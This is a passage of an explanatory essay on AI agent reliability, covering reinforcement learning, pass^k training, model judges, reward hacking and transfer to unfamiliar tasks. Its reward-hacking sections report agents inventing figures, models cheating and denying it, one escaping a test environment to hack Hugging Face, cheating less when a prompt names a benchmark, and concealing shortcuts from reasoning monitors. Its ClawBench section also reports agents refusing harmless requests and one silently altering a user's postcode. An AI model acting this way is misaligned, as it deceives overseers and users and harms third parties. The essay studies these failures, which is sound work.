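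Lucky guesses do not explain this. Yue and colleagues read the untrained model's reasoning on the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They concluded that training had made good solutions more likely but had added no new ones and lost some rare ones. Copying a stronger model's reasoning, by contrast, did extend what a model could solve. They did not claim that all reinforcement learning is limited to solutions the model could already produce, and named longer training and practice with tools as possible ways past that limit.

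Studies soon offered contrary evidence, starting with longer training. In 2025, NVIDIA's ProRL study trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps and reported that it solved problems the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised both pass@1 and pass@256 in three families of models. However, a teacher supplied guidance on the hardest problems, so some of the improvement probably came from the teacher.

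The narrowing also depends on how much weight training gives to hard problems. In software experiments by Decugis and colleagues, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts fell roughly as k^(−b). The exponent b was 0.39 before training and 0.34 after Dr. GRPO, so additional attempts helped less. Dr. GRPO concentrated on problems that the model already solved about half the time, and progress on the hardest ones lagged. When the researchers gave more weight to hard problems, b stayed at 0.37 to 0.39.

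The evidence that training gives agents new abilities is suggestive but limited. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave models 64 attempts at each of 100 questions that needed two searches, the second depending on what the first had found. The trained agent solved 81 questions and the untrained one 77. The trained agent solved five that the untrained one did not and missed one that it did, a difference that could easily be chance. On 100 mathematics problems, which the training did not cover, each agent solved three that the other did not. The Chinese Academy of Sciences team found a more consistent advantage, with trained agents ahead on four interactive benchmarks however many attempts they had.

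No number of failed attempts can prove that a model lacks an ability. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) calculates that after 1,024 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.29%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that pass@k describes only the current model, so it does not set a limit on what training can achieve.

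On long tasks, the distinction between new and existing abilities starts to lose its meaning. When the Chinese Academy of Sciences team gave trained agents command-line tasks, the untrained model might plausibly have taken each of the same actions. But over a whole successful attempt, the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities reached about 228. Taken as a natural logarithm, that means the trained model was about 10^99 times more likely to produce the same attempt. Much of this factor must come from exact wording, since there are many ways to write the same command. Still, if a model would almost never put together a chain of 60 plausible actions, a user could not get that chain from it.

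Steadier performance would be valuable for reliability even if Yue and colleagues were entirely right, because a person who hands over a task gets one attempt and seldom has a way to pick the best of 100. *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight* (2026) reports results for a planning model that attempted each task ten times. The model succeeded every time on 61% of the tasks (its pass^10), sometimes on 36% and never on 3%, for an overall success rate of 85.4%. If training made it always succeed on the tasks where it sometimes did, both pass^10 and the overall success rate would rise to 97% without the model gaining any new abilities.

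GPT-6 Astra would gain less from perfect consistency, which would raise its success rate on ShellBench from 62.5% to roughly 75%, or a little more if further attempts solved tasks it had not solved before.

### Training for consistency directly

Ordinary training maximises the average success rate. Consider two agents that have the same average over two tasks.

| | Uneven agent | Even agent |
|---|---|---|
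| Success on the first task | 100% | 90% |
| Success on the second task | 80% | 90% |
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Average pass^8 | 58% | 43% |
| pass^8 on the weaker task | 17% | 43% |

Maximising the average success rate gives no reason to prefer either agent. Maximising the average pass^8 favours the uneven one, because one task that an agent always completes adds more to that average than two that it usually completes. But someone who needs every task to work repeatedly should prefer the even agent. A developer who wants a high pass^k on every task therefore has to give the weakest tasks more weight in the reward, because replacing one average with another isn't enough.

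Decugis and colleagues show that if a training rule multiplies a task's ordinary update by c(p), where p is the task's success rate, it maximises the average of a function whose slope is c(p). For average pass^k, the multiplier is k·p^(k−1). With k = 8, this makes updates 7.5 times as large for a task at 99% and one-sixteenth as large for one at 50%. The multiplied update is largest at a success rate of k/(k + 1), which is 89% for k = 8. Training for pass@k instead concentrates on tasks with a success rate of 1/(k + 1). *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that this can lower pass@1, because improving hard tasks can interfere with the others.

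Their list also includes a rule that maximises the average of −log(1 − p), which is the number of nines apart from a constant factor, so going from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as going from 90% to 99%. The rule's multiplier is 1/(1 − p), which cancels the factor that makes the signal vanish. In practice, the training program has to estimate p from the group. If one attempt in eight fails, it estimates a failure rate of 1/8 and multiplies the update by eight, even if the true failure rate is one in 1,000. If none fail, there is no signal to multiply. The rule therefore changes how much the model learns from each failure without making failures more frequent. It could also keep adding nines to easy tasks while a hard task stays at zero success.

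FADE, the method Decugis and colleagues propose, moves towards this rule as the average success rate rises. On competitive programming, it did better than fixed rules at every number of attempts they report. However, they designed it to learn quickly and produce a wide range of solutions, not to reach several nines of reliability.

*Beyond the Mean* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method that favours even performance across problems. If F is the failure rate on a randomly chosen problem, ordinary training minimises the mean of F, and training for pass@k minimises the mean of F^k. The new method minimises the sum of the means of F, F², F³ and so on up to a chosen power. This is equivalent to minimising the expected number of attempts before the first success, up to a limit. The even agent would score better on this measure than the uneven one, because its mean F² is 0.01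 rather than 0.02. The method beat strong alternatives on five mathematics benchmarks. But when F is already 1%, F² is only 0.01%, so the method is almost the same as ordinary training for an agent that rarely fails.

Other researchers train agents to improve conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average score of the worst fraction α of results. If each attempt scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, an agent with failure rate q has a CVaR of 1 − q/α, or zero if q is larger than α. At α = 5%, an agent that fails 10% of the time scores zero, and a small improvement doesn't raise its score. One that fails 1% of the time scores 0.8. CVaR gives a useful signal for pass-or-fail tasks only when the agent is already fairly reliable, or when a developer applies it to success rates across tasks, which averages the tasks with the lowest rates.

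It also takes a lot of computation, because simple sampling at α = 1% throws away 99% of the results, as *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out. That paper trains a second sampling process to find bad outputs more often. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains one model that can adopt different values of α when in use, and its results come close to those of models trained for each value separately. However, there is no accepted way to choose α, and the tests relied mainly on scores from other models.

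The clearest gain in consistency comes from *Beyond High-Entropy Exploration* (2025), which changes how much credit GRPO gives to passages the model writes with high confidence, depending on whether they appear in correct or incorrect answers. The researchers measured the worst of 32 answers to each question, which is the same as pass^32 when answers are simply right or wrong. This score rose by 6.1 points for a small mathematics model and 7.8 points for a larger one. Generating 32 answers is practical in mathematics because each one takes seconds or minutes. If an agent needs an hour for each attempt and succeeds 99% of the time, its developer has to run it for about 100 hours to see one failure.

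## Training on work that no program can check

All these methods need a grader that can tell a good result from a bad one. For some mathematics, an almost perfect grader exists. A proof written in Lean, a language for formal proofs, consists of small steps, and a computer checks that each one follows from the axioms or from earlier steps, so a single wrong step makes the proof fail, however convincing it looks. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic's model Claude found the proof with Alpöge's guidance, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. After several independent checks, the communities behind Lean and its mathematics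 library, Mathlib, certified it as correct on 21 November in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, and that the proof adds no axioms. Both checks are tiny compared with the proof. An agent can therefore try to prove a theorem millions of times with almost no risk that training rewards a false proof.

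Suppose the shop owner asks an agent to analyse whether to open a second shop in the next town. A program can check the arithmetic, but not whether the agent considered the right competitors or gave enough weight to the rent. Waiting for the outcome doesn't help much, because it takes years, the owner opens one new shop at most, and a shop can fail even after a sound analysis. Software design has a similar problem, because tests can check whether a program works today but not whether the next programmer will find it easy to change.

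### Turning judgement into a reward

Developers can keep the same learning procedure if they find another way to turn judgement into a number. One way is to reward the agent for meeting a list of criteria. For the shop analysis, the list might require a comparison of rents, an estimate of lost sales at the first shop, and a warning about any figure that is a guess. A judge model marks each criterion as met (c = 1) or not met (c = 0), and the reward is the weighted share:

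R = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i. Eight attempts rarely all get the same score on a long list, so the model can still learn from them when all eight would have passed a simpler test. But the agent gets no reward for doing anything the list leaves out.

In 2025, researchers at Scale AI trained a seven-billion-parameter model this way on medical and scientific questions, with a separate list of criteria for each question. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, the model scored up to about 30% higher, in relative terms, than when trained on a judge's single overall rating. HealthBench also uses criteria and a model judge, so the model may partly have learned to write answers that suit this kind of grading.

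Developers can also train the judge. They usually start with pairs of answers for which people have marked the better one. The judge gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the judge until its scores predict people's choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores two points more than B, the formula gives an 88% chance that people prefer A.

Newer judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and developers train them with reinforcement learning. This is possible because a verdict can have a known right answer even when the work being judged doesn't. In 2025, researchers at Meta assembled about 22,000 pairs of answers. They made many of the pairs by having a model answer both a real request and a distorted version of it, so that the second answer would be a worse response to the real request. The judge earned its full reward only if it picked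 the better answer regardless of which came first. The judges, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, outperformed others of the same sizes. But an answer to the wrong request is fairly easy to spot. Two competent market analyses can be harder to compare because they may differ only in how they treat one doubtful assumption.

Judges also have biases. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. It found that judges' preference for longer answers has weakened, but their preference for their own writing has strengthened. A developer who uses one copy of a model to grade another may therefore reward answers for their familiar style.

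Another approach is to compare attempts with one another, which avoids the need for an absolute scale. With eight attempts, for example, the judge picks the better attempt in each of the 28 possible pairs, and an attempt's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. This still gives a signal when all eight attempts are good. However, the average reward is always one half, so it doesn't show whether the agent is improving. When the attempts are about equally good, the winner may just be the one with the most confident tone.

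In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2 partly by having the model compare pairs of its own answers using a list of criteria. Moonshot kept updating the model's judgement with results from checkable tasks, aiming to improve it on other tasks too. In July 2025, K2 ranked fifth overall, and first among models with public weights, on a leaderboard where people vote between two anonymous answers. It had received more than 3,000 votes, but the ranking reflects all of K2's training, so it is weak evidence about the comparisons alone. Moonshot also warned that its criteria could favour answers that sound confident even when a question is ambiguous, which would be a problem in an agent that should sometimes stop and ask.

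A judge with tools can open the listing cited in the shop analysis, recalculate the forecast, and lower the score if the figures don't match, while a judge that only reads the analysis can't tell whether the agent made up the rent. In 2025, researchers at Google trained a judge with eight billion parameters to write and run code before giving its verdict. Across seven benchmarks, it beat judges that reasoned only in text by up to 6.4% when scoring single answers and up to 7.7% when choosing between two.

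Tools help a judge most with facts and calculations, which a program could almost check anyway. The judge also has to inspect the right things. The Center for AI Safety's judge for freelance projects could open the agents' files but still missed the faked bathroom picture.

### How training exploits a grader's mistakes

Testing a judge before training shows how it grades the agent's current work, but training changes that work. The agent comes to use higher-scoring strategies more often, whether they score higher because the results are better or because the judge has a weakness.

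Suppose an agent writes honest market analyses 99% of the time and invents convincing figures the other 1%. The judge accepts the 80% of honest analyses that are good and rejects the rest. It also accepts 95% of the analyses with invented figures, none of which are good. The judge is right about 99% of all attempts, which would look excellent in a test.

Let a be the average reward for honest work (0.80), b the average reward for invention (0.95), and x the share of attempts that invent figures. Training raises the average reward, a(1 − x) + bx, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, the best the agent can do under these rules is

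odds of inventing after training = odds before training × e^((b − a)/β)

A smaller β lets training change the model more.

| | Attempts that invent figures | Attempts the judge accepts | Attempts that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 80% | 79% |
| After training, β = 0.1 | 4% | 81% | 77% |
| After training, β = 0.05 | 17% | 83% | 67% |
| After training, β = 0.02 | 95% | 94% | 4% |

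In the last row, the measured success rate has risen by 14 points while nearly all the good work has disappeared. The judge hasn't changed, but it now misjudges 90% of attempts. Even if the agent had at first invented figures in only one of 10,000 attempts, too few for most tests to detect, the same training would raise the share of attempts with invented figures to 15%.

Agents can usually get better at honest work, though the example assumes that they can't. Invention spreads only while it earns more reward than honest work, so training would make it rarer if the judge accepted 98% of honest analyses. Reward hacking is therefore most likely to spread on tasks that the agent often fails, which are also the ones that give the most training signal. A developer can limit the damage by having people read some of the accepted results throughout training, and by correcting the judge when they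 find a shortcut.

Researchers at Tencent described an extreme case in 2025. They were training a model with a judge that compared the model's answers with known correct ones. The model stopped solving the problems and wrote only the short phrases that usually introduce a solution, because the judge accepted these as correct.

### How common reward hacking is

The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

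*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a December test by the security company Gray Swan in which rates of reward hacking ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test covered 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1% and Grok 4.7 was at 50.9%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Gray Swan counts both tampering with the scoring program and reaching a goal in a harmful way as reward hacking. In one case, an agent asked to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using.

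A low cheating rate in a test may not carry over to ordinary work. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate in one environment fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt identified the environment as a benchmark.

An agent can also learn to satisfy the judge instead of the user without tampering with the scoring program. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is a reviewer's impression, not a measurement, but it is compatible with Astra's 0.8% in Gray Swan's test, because an agent can pad a report with whatever impresses a judge without breaking any rule.

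The consequences can extend beyond the task. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. InternetUA also mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

### Google's accidental penalty

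Models often mention a shortcut in their written reasoning before they take it, so developers read that reasoning for signs of reward hacking. They could also penalise the model for mentioning a shortcut there. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes what happened when a small training run, not part of any released model, accidentally included such a penalty.

Words related to hacking appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning. But signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, according to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end, so someone who relied on the reasoning alone would have missed a growing share of them. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

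Under the penalty, the model could score better by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them, and the second option had no downside. In a similar run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. These were small runs, and larger models may respond differently. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the episode to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

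### How well models judge open-ended work

Models that supply the rewards for open-ended work have to judge it well. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this on AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The discussion helped, partly because some disagreements came from one person misreading a proposal. Agreement was 53% before the discussion, and 68% afterwards for judgements in which the researchers were strongly confident.

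Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements in which the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the recorded preference on 77% of the 92 remaining pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60%, which is at the top of the 40% to 60% range that random guessing would produce in about 95% of such tests. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although both were among the strongest agents at the time.

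Newer models have not done better. Sarah Wang reran the test in November and found that two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, 2026). With 92 pairs, a score slightly below chance may be bad luck, but there is no sign that this kind of judgement improves with general ability.

There are reasons not to read too much into these scores. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 reasoned very briefly and couldn't search the web. Fable 5 also scored higher, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it.

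If a judge's errors are random, a developer can average them out with more comparisons. To establish which of two strategies is better, a judge that picks the better one 60% of the time needs about ten times as many comparisons as one that picks it 77% of the time. But if the judge has a consistent bias, such as a preference for proposals that repeat the wording of the question, the agent only learns that bias more thoroughly from more comparisons.

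The human figure also limits how precisely anyone can measure reliability on such work. A model with judgement as good as the researchers' would still score about 77%, so nobody could tell from this test whether it was 90% or 99.9% reliable.

Models look much better when their ideas are judged by experimental results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran them. The study measured how much compute each model needed to match the best human expert on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and each run cost about a thirtieth as much.

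*TasteVal* supplies the research problem, so it doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. It also lets the model learn from results as it goes, which nobody can do when judging a proposal on paper. A developer could use a score like this as a training reward, but each attempt takes up to 40 hours on a high-end AI chip.

### Will progress carry over?

On one view, better judges will bring to open-ended work the same gains that automatic checking brought to mathematics and code. Judging a market analysis is often easier than writing one, and a judge can do part of the job by looking up facts. Because judges are models, a stronger model could also make a stronger judge, which could then train a stronger agent. The TASTE scores cast doubt on this last argument, because the newest models are much better agents but no better at judging proposals.

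*"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) is also optimistic, but for different reasons. Todd argues that verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on hard-to-check tasks but take longer, and that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on the harder-to-check tasks. One example is a benchmark of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, on which models would match experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend since 2023 continued. Another is a set of realistic legal tasks, of which GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November.

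A success rate of 16% is a big improvement on zero but still far from the first nine (90%). Todd's examples are also tasks that somebody has found a way to score. Progress could be slower on work that nobody knows how to score, and without scores nobody could plot it on a graph.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think most tests of whether AI can automate AI research rely on tasks that are easy to check. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

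METR's November update provides similar evidence. Its researchers asked models to design new evaluations of AI and considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results show a gap, but a single round of tests can't show that it is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with newer models. Whether the gap grows also depends on how people measure it. Suppose agents can do checkable tasks that take a person 48 hours, that this time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and that open-ended work follows the same curve two years behind. The horizon for open-ended work would then be about 28 minutes. A year later, the horizons would be about 480 hours for checkable tasks and just under five hours for open-ended work. The difference in hours would have grown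 tenfold, which fits the description of a growing chasm, but open-ended work would still be two years behind, as Todd suggests.

The disagreement is therefore about whether the delay is getting longer. *TasteVal* finds mixed evidence even for a single skill, research taste. The best models' research taste has doubled about every three months since December 2025 when measured by computing efficiency, compared with every 14 months before that. It has kept doubling about every 14.6 months when measured by the final quality of the models' results.

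## Tasks unlike those the agent was trained on

An agent can do badly at a kind of task because nobody can grade it automatically, or because the agent had little practice with similar tasks during training.

A task can be new to the shop owner's agent in several ways. The shop may keep its accounts in a program sold in only one country, with menus the agent has never seen. The owner may ask for work from another profession, such as a customs declaration, which has its own rules about what is correct. The agent may know both the work and the software but lack a fact that only people in the shop know, such as that the owner pays the baker in cash. METR points out that most real work relies on context of this kind, including earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. The agent may also know each step but have never combined so many in one task, with every decision depending on the last.

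Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of tasks of the types it was trained on and 40% of all others. If w is the share of familiar tasks in a test, its average success rate is

0.95w + 0.40(1 − w)

| Familiar tasks in the test | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 95% |
| 90% | 89.5% |
| 50% | 67.5% |
| 10% | 45.5% |
| 0% | 40% |

An evaluator can therefore report any figure from 40% to 95% for the same agent, even if every task is graded correctly. In the 90% row, the unfamiliar tenth of the tasks causes more than half of the failures (6 of the 10.5 per 100 tasks). A user whose task is in that tenth has a 40% chance of success, whatever the agent's average.

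### How uneven agents are

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) compared nine benchmarks from different fields, using published scores instead of new experiments. It estimated how long each task takes a person and fitted much the same logistic curve as for software tasks. Where a benchmark gave only an overall score, METR assumed that doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, the average on its own tasks.

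Time horizons for software, science questions and competition mathematics were between 50 and 200 minutes, and doubled every two to six months. For visual computer use, in which an agent operates websites and desktop programs, they were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, which put computer use about two years behind. The time horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months. These estimates are rough, because many of the benchmarks had no measured human times. Inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for part of the gap in computer use. On OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, the developers had traced 75% of the failures they examined to such clicks.

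Those levels are out of date. People complete about 73% of OSWorld's tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds, and Epoch AI once put the best agents at a little over 40%. Claude Fable 5 scores 85.0% on a revised version, according to the marketing blog Brandrums. Computer use still seems to lag far behind software work. If the odds of failure rise 1.8-fold with each doubling of task length, as METR assumed, an 85% success rate on two-minute tasks corresponds to a 50% horizon of roughly 15 minutes, about a fiftieth of the 12 hours METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 on software tasks. Faulty tasks may be lowering the OSWorld score, so the real horizon could be longer. On OSWorld 2.0, which has 108 much longer workflows, the best score is 44.3%.

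*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, is the broadest test of professional work. It has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, including brain imaging, legal fees and the design of machine parts. More than 250 professionals supplied projects they had already finished, many of which had taken days or weeks. The agent works on a remote computer with the professional software installed, and a program usually compares its files with a hidden reference. In many tasks, the agent scores zero if it fails a required condition. For example, it scores zero if the path it plans for a cutting tool would cause a collision, however accurate the finished part would be.

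In July, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reported that the best agent, GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness, completed 26.2% of the tasks, and that agents averaged 2.6% on the hardest tier. Sun and colleagues have since revised these figures to 24.0% and less than 1%. In the revised results, no agent completed more than one of the 38 hardest tasks.

Newer models do better. The table combines figures from the revised paper, Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), and two leaderboards published by Snorkel AI, a funder of the benchmark (*Agents' Last Exam* and *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*).

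| Agent | Tasks completed, first version | Tasks completed, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 24.0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 30.6% | 30.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 34.2% | 42.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 38.2% | 43.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon in ALE-Claw | – | 45.9% |

The best score on the first version rose by 14 points. This is a fairer comparison than 24% to 46%, because the 46% is from version 1.1, which has a different set of 122 tasks. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score five to eight points higher on version 1.1 than on the first version. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over GPT-6 Astra is four tasks, which could be chance. Version 1.1 has no separate score for the hardest tier.

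Agents that fail a task often get most of it right. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, averages 77.4% when partial credit is counted. By the same measure, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 averaged about 55% to 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, but below 25% in education. Sun and colleagues suggest that the fields differ because training includes far more practice with tools in those close to programming.

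They also sorted the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 by cause. In about three quarters, the agent had misunderstood the task or chosen the wrong approach, and the rest were failures of execution. Agents tended to write an improvised script instead of opening the program that a professional would use, which looks like unfamiliarity, though the tasks are also long. GPT-5.5 in Codex completes 82% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, but only 23.3% of the Berkeley tasks that need no graphical software. Length, difficulty and unfamiliar professions could all contribute to that drop, and the two scores don't show how much each one matters.

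Giving a task to people with different amounts of experience is one way to tell whether it is unfamiliar to the agent or simply hard. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) had 55 people value companies from the same files the agents received. Senior analysts averaged 88.3, junior analysts 66.0 and finance students 43.2, while the best agent scored 53.4. Experience clearly makes this work easier, and the agent lacked some of what analysts gain from it. The comparison is slightly unfair to the agents because they had a time limit, while the people had none and typically spent three and a half to four and a half hours on each task.

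### What happens on live websites

Developers often test web agents on copies of websites. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead tests them on 144 live websites, with 153 everyday tasks such as ordering food, applying for a job or requesting an insurance quote. A person first completed each task, and the researchers identified the final request that would place the order or submit the form. When an agent sends that request, the test software records and blocks it, so the order or form never reaches the website. A model then compares the agent's work with the person's.

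Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 33.3% of the ClawBench tasks, the highest score, and GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%. Sonnet 4.6 was also the judge, but human reviewers gave it a slightly higher score of 34.6%. *33%！Claude、GPT、Gemini 在真实网站上集体翻车，ClawBench 把 AI agent 打回原形* (2026), published in September by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reported the same results and noted that leading models score 65% to 75% on older web benchmarks. Sixty-eight of the tasks were completed by none of the eight models. All eight date from early 2026 or before, so current agents may do much better.

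Success varied by type of task. Sonnet 4.6 completed 62% of the shopping tasks but none of the job searches. Some categories are very small, however, and Sonnet 4.6's 50% in finance represents three tasks out of six.

Agents fail ClawBench tasks for reasons other than unfamiliarity. Some websites blocked automated agents, which better form-filling wouldn't solve. Agents also refused harmless requests or stopped just before submitting. On one cosmetics site, Sonnet 4.6 found the right product and reached the checkout, but stopped halfway through typing the street address, after 121 actions. In failed attempts, it often repeated actions that hadn't worked, and it took a median of 120 actions, compared with 64 in successful ones. Qwen 3.5 coped better with one unfamiliar form, an insurance questionnaire of about 40 screens. When the form rejected a Canadian postcode, the model entered an American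 one and submitted the form, though a real customer in Canada would have wanted to know about the change.

A task's subject explains little of the variation in how well agents do. 机器之心's *AI Agent为什么总是不稳定？* (2026) describes LiveClawBench, a set of 134 assistant tasks from Samsung and several universities. Among strong models, a task's subject explained about 9.6% of the variation in scores. The factors that made the task complicated, such as having to coordinate several services or infer an unstated goal, explained about 18.6%. Most of the variation had other causes. A developer who trains an agent on more email or calendar tasks may therefore miss what makes a particular task hard.

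### Testing for transfer

Developers usually check for memorisation by withholding some tasks from training and testing the agent on them. Withholding a few tasks from every application shows whether the agent can do new tasks in software it has practised with. To find out whether it can use new software, the developer has to withhold whole applications. Testing whether an agent trained on sales and scheduling can do accounts requires withholding every accounting program, because practice with one makes the others familiar.

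Mind2Web, a 2023 dataset of recorded actions on 137 websites, allows all three comparisons. One model trained on it chose and carried out the correct next step 52% of the time for new tasks on familiar websites, 39% on new websites, and 40% in entirely new fields. A new field was no harder than a new website, which suggests that unfamiliar page layouts caused most of the drop. The model was small and old, but a test that withheld only individual tasks from training would not have shown this drop, however capable the model.

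Tests of this kind need many applications. If differences between applications account for 20% of the variance, 400 tasks split evenly across four withheld applications provide only about as much information as 19 independent tasks, after correcting for clustering. Splitting the 400 tasks across 40 applications would raise that to about 143.

Keeping tasks secret also doesn't ensure that they differ from the ones an agent was trained on. The Berkeley team publishes only about a tenth of its tasks and replaces the public ones over time, which makes it hard to train on the answers. But some tasks are variations on one procedure, including 18 that each use a different workpiece for the same type of cutting machine. If a developer trained an agent on one of these tasks and an evaluator tested it on the other 17, a good score would show only that the agent had learned that procedure.

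Outside evaluators don't know what a commercial model practised during training. They can test it on software written after the model was finished, or on a company's private tools. The agent may still have trained on similar programs, so evaluators should also record how much practice it needs before it succeeds as often as it does on familiar software.

### Building practice environments by hand

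The most direct response is to train the agent on more kinds of tasks, so that fewer are unfamiliar. Engineers copy an application, fill it with realistic data, and write tasks and graders for it, as Amazon does with its replicas of business software. The agent can then make thousands of attempts without touching a real customer's records.

*APEX-Agents* (2026) shows what it takes to build such environments, though its own are for testing. Investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers helped to create 33 simulated projects with files and office software, and wrote 480 tasks set in them. Each task takes an experienced professional one to two hours. The best agent completed 24.0% in January. By September the best score was 75.5%, for Claude Sonnet 5.5, according to *APEX Benchmarks* by Mercor, the company that owns the benchmark. By then Mercor had cut the benchmark to 240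 tasks, clarified many of them and changed the judge (Mercor, 2026). Some of the rise must come from clearer tasks. The rest could reflect better general ability or practice on similar projects, and only testing on professions withheld from training could separate the two.

There is good evidence that practice helps agents with new tasks of the same kind. In the Meta experiment on software repair, the success rate rose about as much on tasks the agent had not practised as on those it had. This does not show that practising software repair would help with a different kind of task, such as completing customs declarations.

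Building tasks by hand is also slow. Maintainers spent 40 hours on each FrontierCode task. At that rate, building 100 tasks in each of Berkeley's 55 fields would take 220,000 hours, or about 110 working years. Copies also leave out details such as the login checks and complicated forms that agents failed to get past in ClawBench.

### Generating environments

A program or a language model can produce practice tasks far more easily than people can. Procgen, which OpenAI released in 2019, generates an effectively unlimited number of levels for 16 simple video games. Agents trained on a few hundred levels did much worse on new ones. In some games, they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to do as well on new levels as on familiar ones. Variety clearly helped, but the agents were tested only on new levels of games they already knew.

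For software, a 2025 effort called SWE-smith used scripts and language models to plant bugs in 128 Python projects, which produced about 50,000 tasks. A model with 32 billion parameters was trained on a stronger model's successful attempts at some of these tasks. It solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark whose projects SWE-smith had left out. The training transferred to new projects, but they were in the same programming language and involved the same type of work.

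This method suits software because a project's existing tests can check whether a planted bug has been fixed. In other fields, a model has to create both the task and the grader, and it can only draw on what it has learned. If it has never learned how customs brokers handle a disputed tariff code, it will generate customs tasks without such disputes, and an agent could master all of them and still fail on the first real shipment that involves one. Developers also tend to discard generated tasks that no agent can solve, since many of them are broken, but this removes some of the sound tasks that an agent could have learned the most from.

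### Training on records of real use

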